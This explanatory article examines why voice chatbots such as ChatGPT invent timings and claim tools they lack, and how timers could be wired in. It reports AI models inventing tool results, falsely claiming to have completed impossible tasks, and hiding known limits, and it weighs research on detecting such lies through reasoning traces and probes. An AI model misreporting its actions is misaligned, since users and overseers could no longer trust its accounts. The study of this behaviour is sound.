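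A model's instructions and training can both mislead it about which tools it has. The instructions may list the available tools without saying that there are no others, so the model has to infer that it has no timer. Its training text contains many conversations in which phones and smart speakers set timers, as well as descriptions of other versions of ChatGPT with other tools. A company may also train a model with a tool and then run it without that tool. Transluce raised this as a possible reason for o3's claims, because a model that often ran code in training may keep reporting that it has run code after the tool is removed.

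A model can check whether a clock tool works by calling it. If the call returns an error or nothing, the model has evidence in its context that the tool doesn't work. OpenAI has tested how models respond to this kind of evidence by giving them a browsing tool that returned only errors and programming tasks they could not complete. The table shows the share of deceptive responses from the thinking versions in both tests and in real traffic.

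| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool that doesn't work | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The first row is encouraging, since the models after o3 mostly stopped inventing the contents of pages they couldn't open. The other two rows don't show steady progress, though the rise on programming tasks may be less serious than it looks. In some of these tasks the request didn't match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely report success.

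OpenAI looked for several kinds of deception in real traffic, including claims by a model to be working in the background when it wasn't. Caswell's cookie timer would be an example of this kind.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the testing firm Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. In 29% of samples, the model claimed to have completed it, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A newer and more capable model can report its own actions less reliably than the one it replaces.

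The same article covers a test of whether models recognise what they don't know. AA-Omniscience asks 6,000 expert-level questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get fully right:

*wrong / (wrong + partly wrong + declined)*

GPT-5.5 scored 86%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 50% and Claude Opus 4.7 36%. The score is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 34 wrong and declines 6 scores 34/40, or 85%, although it was wrong on only 34% of all the questions. GPT-5.5's score therefore shows that when it lacked the answer, it usually gave one anyway. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's later figures fell from 12.2% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but a rate that low may well measure something different, such as errors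 among all answers.

A model that can't answer could also ask for the information it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that in health conversations GPT-5.4 asked for much less additional information than the older GPT-5.2, and lists this among its main weaknesses when details may be missing. The equivalent in the mile run would be a chatbot that never asks whether the runner wore a watch.

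None of these tests covers what a voice model says about its own abilities. The evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) cover disallowed content. Testing this is important for GPT-Live because it has few tools of its own and passes harder work to another model, so what "I" can do depends on which model "I" refers to.

### Whether to call it lying

Much of the press, including Windows Central, called ChatGPT's behavior lying, and Sherman went further by claiming that OpenAI had programmed it to lie. The argument for calling it lying is based on what the user experiences. ChatGPT stated something false, presented it as "the real time", and stuck to it when Husk gave it several chances to back down. People would call a human timekeeper who did that a liar without needing to know what happened in his brain.

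OpenAI uses the word too. It defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, and lists "lying about what tools returned" as one kind. This definition is practical because it doesn't require an intention or a belief, and a company can check a claim against its software's records and see that no tool ran. It is also very broad. The GPT-5.4 document counts asking users for unnecessary confirmation as deceptive, though few people would call that a lie.

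Researchers who study honesty tend to require more. Anthropic's work on detecting lies treats a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates a model's accuracy, or whether its beliefs are correct, from its honesty, or whether it states what it believes. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and most of the leading models it tested would lie under pressure. By this standard, a model that has wrongly concluded it has a timer is mistaken rather than lying when it claims to have timed a run.

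The choice of word matters because the two faults need different remedies. Telling a mistaken model clearly that it has no timer should correct the error, but a model that already has this information and contradicts it needs different training.

A third possibility, which neither side's terms describe well, is that the model has no belief about the run at all. It may produce a time because a time usually comes next, with nothing inside it that represents the figure as true or false. ChatGPT gave different figures for two equally short runs, which fits this explanation better than a settled but mistaken belief about how long Husk had been away. The figures are weaker evidence about its claim to have a timer, which it made consistently.

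Reading a model's chain of thought can sometimes distinguish these cases. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes a 2024 example in which OpenAI's researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open web addresses, but it answered without telling them. Calling this "lying" is easy to defend, because the model had written down the fact it withheld. In *MIRAGE*, by contrast, the reasoning described the missing picture as though it were present. The answers in both cases would have looked equally confident to a user.

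Reasoning that contains no admission is weaker evidence, since a model could in principle leave out incriminating steps. Current models seem to be bad at this. When OpenAI told GPT-5.4 to control features of its reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. But checking a model's chain of thought is only possible if it writes one, and ChatGPT's old voice mode probably didn't.

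Researchers could give such a model the same instructions in separate conversations, asking it neutrally in some which tools it has and asking it in others to time a run. If it reliably said it had no timer when asked neutrally, but claimed to be timing the runner, it would be contradicting something it could otherwise state. If it claimed to have a timer in both settings, error would be the better explanation.

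Training for honesty offers another test. Anthropic found that general training against deception, along with prompts that encourage honesty, did the most to make its test models truthful. If such training, with no mention of timers, led the voice model to say that it had no timer, the model probably already contained that information. The researchers would also have to ask about an ability the model does have, in case the training had only made it deny having any ability.

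The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found that a simple classifier can detect from a model's internal numbers when it is answering without an image. A similar signal for "no timer" would show that the information was present, but not that the model used it. A probe can likewise find a letter count that never appears in the model's answer. To test whether the model used the signal, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model's claim changed.

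Nobody has published any of these tests for the voice mode that Husk used. Its second conversation comes closest to a lie, because Altman's statement that it had no timer was by then in its context. But ChatGPT responded as if Altman meant other voice models, and it would give the same reply whether it had misunderstood which model he meant or had understood and was denying what he said.

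## Timers that work: connecting the model to a clock

ChatGPT's claim to have a timer would have been true if OpenAI had connected the voice model to one, which takes little code. The host software, the ordinary program that runs the conversation, already has a clock. It only has to give the model two tools, which a developer might name `start_stopwatch` and `stop_stopwatch`.

### A stopwatch made of two tool calls

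When a runner says "Time me. Go," such a system works through these steps:

| Clock | Part of the system | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Model | Calls `start_stopwatch` |
| 14:03:10 | Host | Stores the time under the label `run-1` and returns `{"id": "run-1", "status": "running"}` |
| 14:03:11 | Model | Tells the runner that the stopwatch is running |
| 14:11:52 | Model | Hears "I'm back" and calls `stop_stopwatch` for `run-1` |
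| 14:11:52 | Host | Subtracts 14:03:10 from 14:11:52 and returns `{"elapsed_seconds": 522}` |
| 14:11:53 | Model | Says "You took 8 minutes and 42 seconds" |

The start time stays in storage between the two calls, so neither the model nor the host has to do anything. It stays there even if a long conversation forces the software to shorten the context. If the model loses the label `run-1`, it could use a tool that lists the host's running stopwatches, provided the developer has added one.

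The host should do the subtraction because ordinary code gets it right every time. The model then only has to state the result in a sentence, and the host can make that easier by returning "8 minutes 42 seconds" instead of 522 seconds.

The host reads its clock when each call arrives, slightly after the runner has spoken, so

*measured time = true time + delay at the stop − delay at the start*

If the start call arrives 0.8 seconds after "Go" and the stop call 2.3 seconds after "I'm back", the measured time is 1.5 seconds too long, whereas equal delays would cancel out. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live can pass tool calls to a second model, which may make the delays longer and less consistent. The host can avoid most of this error by using the times when it received the runner's words.

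### A timestamp on every message

A simpler remedy, which needs no tools, is for the host to timestamp the messages. It writes 14:03:10 before the message containing "Go" and 14:11:52 before "I'm back", and the model subtracts the first time from the second.

Timestamps work even if the model never starts a stopwatch. They also let it answer questions that nobody planned for, such as how long ago the user mentioned putting a cake in the oven. They add perhaps ten tokens to each message.

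But the model now has to do the arithmetic, and some agents in earlier experiments made little use of the timestamps they received. A model is less likely to overlook the timestamps when a runner asks for his time than when a user asks about the weather again after three days. A cautious developer could still combine the two designs, recording the times as timestamps and using a small tool to subtract them.

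A full-duplex model receives a stream of sound instead of separate messages, so the host would have to insert the time into the stream. Inserting a timestamp every ten seconds would add 60 timestamps, or about 600 tokens, to a ten-minute run. That is small compared with the 7,500 frames of audio a model like Moshi would receive in that time.

### Why a countdown needs more

A ten-minute countdown starts the same way. The model calls a tool such as `set_timer` with 600 seconds, and the host calculates that the timer will end at 14:13:10. A turn-based model stays idle after its reply, so the host has to act first when the timer ends.

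When a timer ends, the app can play an alarm sound, which doesn't involve the model. Or it can add a line such as "timer finished" to the context and request a reply, so the assistant can say, for example, that the cookies are ready. The second method takes more work because the user may be speaking or may have closed the app.

A full-duplex model keeps running forward passes, so it could speak as soon as the host's message reached it, but only while the session is open. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT Voice, a session can end when it reaches a usage limit, a maximum length or the limit of its context. Since 7 August 2026, the mobile app has also checked whether the user is still there when a background conversation seems inactive, and it ends the session if nobody answers (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A user who leaves his phone on the kitchen counter for ten minutes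 could come back to a closed session. The countdown therefore needs to run in something that keeps going after the session ends, such as the phone's clock app.

Developers who build on GPT-Live-1 may have another way to provide a working timer. The voice model can pass a request to the developer's application, which sends back text for the model to speak. OpenAI's example connects the model to the coding agent Codex. An application could in principle accept a request for a ten-minute timer, wait ten minutes in ordinary code and then send back "the timer has finished".

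### How the older assistants set timers

Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant could all set timers years before ChatGPT existed. They originally turned speech into text, matched the text to a fixed command, and picked out the details the command required. "Set a timer for ten minutes" became something like `SetTimer(duration = 10 minutes)`. The assistant passed this to a timer program and answered with a prepared sentence with the duration filled in.

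In The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, describes the old system as a web of rule-based, deterministic algorithms. Engineers had to program every feature separately, from timers to lamps, so the old Alexa was rigid and people had to learn the phrases it recognised. When a request matched no command, Alexa apologised. It had no prepared sentence for a timer it couldn't start, so it was unlikely to make up a timer.

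It could still be wrong about a timer it did support. In January 2020, a Sonos forum user (inopinatus, 2020) reported that Alexa, on two of the company's speakers, sometimes confirmed a timer but later answered "No timer is set" when asked about it. At other times the timer started without any confirmation. The user estimated that these faults affected about half of all timers, and said the same commands worked consistently on Amazon's own speakers. False confirmations are therefore older than language models in voice assistants, although the cause here was probably a lost message between two pieces of software.

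### What happened when language models took over

Amazon put a language model into Alexa in 2025 and called the result Alexa+. Rausch said this forced the company to rebuild many of the old processes, because language models are "stochastic", meaning the same request can lead to different outputs. A fixed command always runs the same code, but a language model has to generate the right call each time, and it may word the call differently or leave it out.

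Early users of Alexa+ had trouble with basic functions. Kevin Roose of the New York Times found it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks", 9to5Mac reports. According to Futurism, he said on his podcast that it could no longer reliably set and cancel alarms. When he told it to cancel an alarm, a command he thought he had given about a thousand times before, it did not respond.

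Other reports describe different faults:

- A review that Siegler quotes describes asking Alexa+ to run a bathroom fan for 15 minutes. Sometimes it said "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off. The reviewer tried a dozen times without getting a consistent response.
- A tester for Notebookcheck set a cooking timer, and Alexa confirmed it. A few minutes later the timer was gone, apparently because Alexa had taken part of a nearby conversation for an instruction to cancel it.

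The fan request needs a countdown, since the system has to act after 15 minutes without another request. It did the first half of the job but not the second. The cooking timer failed in the opposite way to Husk's mile, because the software really did change a timer without being asked. These are individual experiences, some from an early preview, so they can't show how often Alexa+ fails. Rausch admitted in August 2025 that "some edges to sand" remained, and said Amazon would soon fix many of the flaws.

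### Gemini and the phone's own clock

Google's Gemini, which is replacing Google Assistant on Android phones, uses the phone's clock app for timing. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* suggests the prompt "I want to time my run. Start stopwatch." Husk asked ChatGPT to do almost exactly this. The clock app measures and displays the time, so Gemini doesn't have to make up a number.

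Gemini can start and resume a stopwatch by voice, but if the user asks it to pause or reset the stopwatch, it only opens the clock app, where the user has to tap the button. A runner would have to get his phone out at the end of the mile, as he would without an assistant. On a phone that uses a clock app from another developer, Gemini can manage alarms and timers but not the stopwatch.

In the first half of 2026, some users who asked Gemini for a timer saw "Action failed" on the screen although the timer was running. PhoneArena's *Why some Pixel and Android users are experiencing alarm/timer confusion* explains that the request had usually got through, but Gemini had stopped waiting before the clock app's confirmation arrived. A later PhoneArena opinion piece reported that Google called this a known issue. The suggested workaround was to switch a setting off and on again.

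When no confirmation arrives, either the request or the reply to it may have been lost. The message "Action failed" is correct only if the request was lost, and a user who sees it may ask again and end up with two timers. The software could instead check which timers are running in the clock app before it reports anything. If the check gets no response, the accurate reply is that it couldn't confirm the timer.

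The opinion piece also describes the reverse error. Gemini told the writer it had added an event to her calendar, but the calendar was empty. She considers silent failures like this especially damaging because the user gets no error message to show that something went wrong.

### A year of repairs on Google's speakers

Google has also put Gemini into its smart speakers, as Gemini for Home. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a home can't switch back to Google Assistant afterwards, so faults in alarms and timers matter more than they would in an optional feature. Google's release notes (2026) and Android Authority's reports (2026) record a series of fixes.

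| Date in 2026 | Change to alarms and timers |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Commands for timers, alarms and reminders become more reliable |
| 17 March | Google fixes recurring alarms and snoozing; users can ask for a timer's original length as well as the time left |
| 28 April | Timer commands run faster |
| 5 May | Google resolves mix-ups between AM and PM in alarms |
| Early August | Gemini gets better at reporting the time left and at requests such as a timer for a soft-boiled egg |

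These entries give no failure rates before or after the changes, and Google notes that it writes its release notes with Gemini's help and that they may need correcting. But the entries do indicate where the difficulty lies. The speakers had a working clock throughout, and most of the repairs changed how the software interpreted a request or how quickly it carried it out.

A language model can add to a timer by choosing how long it should run. Google says users of *Gemini for Home* can ask for an egg timer without knowing how long an egg takes. The model supplies a usual cooking time from its training, and the timer program measures it. The model's knowledge only sets the length of a real countdown, whereas in Husk's video ChatGPT used its knowledge of usual mile times in place of a measurement.

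In August 2026, voice alarms stopped working for some Google Home users for several days. Android Authority's *Google Home made users say the weirdest thing to set an alarm* (2026) reports that some could set an alarm only for an exact hour, while others could set one if they first said "Hey Google, hi". Google announced a fix on 25 August. The fault also affected speakers that still ran the older Google Assistant, so the cause was probably a system that both assistants shared rather than the language model.

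### Where ChatGPT stands

OpenAI's release notes from 27 February to 30 October 2026 don't mention a timer or stopwatch for ChatGPT Voice. *Nota Keluaran* (2026), a partly Malay edition of the notes, also has no mention of one for 10 to 16 November. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, because a company can release a small feature without announcing it.

Several changes come close:

| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT | What it could contribute to timing |
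|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Scheduled tasks become faster and more reliable | Software that sends a reminder at a set time |
| 21 August | ChatGPT accounts better for the user's local time | Possibly a clock reading in the context |
| 23 September | Live, the full-duplex voice option, can use plugins | A way to connect an outside timer |
| 7 October | GPT-6 can add interactive tools to its answers | Possibly a stopwatch that the user taps |
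| 15 October | Live moves to GPT-Live-1.1 | Nothing that the notes mention |

Scheduled tasks solve the hardest part of a countdown, because software outside the model starts the work at the scheduled time. A task can't run more than once an hour, which rules out an alert every ten minutes but not necessarily a single reminder ten minutes from now. OpenAI doesn't state how punctual the reminders are, or whether a user can set one up by talking to Live.

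OpenAI describes the August change as a better sense of local time during a conversation, which suggests that the software gives the model the time more often or more precisely than before. The model could time a run if each message included the time to the second, but not if it learned only whether it was morning or evening. OpenAI doesn't explain how the feature works or whether it applies to Voice.

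Plugins could provide the timer that Altman said in April was missing. He guessed then that a good version might take another year. A developer would still have to offer a plugin with a stopwatch, and the user would have to connect it. Some plugin actions also need approval, which the user can give only on the screen. A timer may well be harmless enough not to need approval, but if it did, it would be of little use to someone who had already started running.

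As of 30 October, OpenAI's help page advises users to check important answers to time-sensitive questions but doesn't mention timers. It lists three voice options, whose availability depends on the user's plan. Standard transcribes speech before answering, Advanced is the previous real-time voice, and Live runs on GPT-Live-1.1. A complaint that "ChatGPT Voice" can't keep time could therefore be about any of the three.

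Nobody appears to have published a test of timers in GPT-Live-1.1, although a short video or a small review would be easy to miss. It is unclear whether Husk would get a real time, an honest refusal or another invented figure today.

### What a working tool leaves to the model

Connecting a timer supplies the missing input, but the model still has to call the timer when somebody wants one and leave it alone when two people in the kitchen are talking about something else. The models in Su and colleagues' appointment experiment called a clock reliably when they needed one, but they were text models answering written questions, without a hurried speaker or background noise.

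Spoken requests are messier. Someone may say "Set a timer for ten, no, make it twelve minutes", and an assistant that acts on the first number starts the wrong countdown. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 on requests with pauses, hesitations and self-corrections, using one measure for the sequence of tool calls and another for the spoken answer. Scoring them separately makes sense because a system can start the right timer but misstate its length, or confirm a timer it never started.

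OpenAI also reports that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra working in the background, ranked first on Tau3, a benchmark that measures the share of customer-service tasks voice agents complete for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. On Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1. Both results are OpenAI's own. The Tau3 ranking doesn't show how often GPT-Live-1 makes a wrong call, and none of the tasks OpenAI describes involves a clock.

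The closest measurement of how often models misreport a failed tool call comes from OpenAI's test of text models with a broken browsing tool. If a voice model handled a broken timer no better than GPT-5.2 handled the browser, about one in eleven users whose timer failed would get a false account of what happened. The comparison is rough because the voice model is a different system and a timer is a much simpler tool than a browser.

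Small error rates add up even over the three steps of a single timed run. If the model has a 99% chance each of making the start call, making the stop call and repeating the result correctly, the chance that the whole run goes well is

*0.99³ ≈ 0.97*

Someone who times one run a day would then get a failure about once a month, which is poor reliability for a kitchen timer, even if it would be respectable for a chatbot.

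Developers can take some of these steps away from the model. One proposal, in PhoneArena's opinion piece, is to keep Google Assistant's proven system for alarms and timers and leave open-ended questions to Gemini. Fixed code would then both start the timer and confirm it, as in the old assistants. The difficulty would be in deciding which system should handle a request. "Set a timer for ten minutes" is easy to recognise, but "I'm off round the park, see if I can beat yesterday" is a request for a stopwatch that contains none of the usual words.

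The host can also check the model's replies before the user receives them. It has a record of every tool call, so if a reply includes "I've started the timer" and the record contains no successful start, the host can hold the reply back and have the model try again. This works well for text, but a full-duplex voice model speaks while it is still generating, so the user may hear the false sentence and start running before the host catches it.
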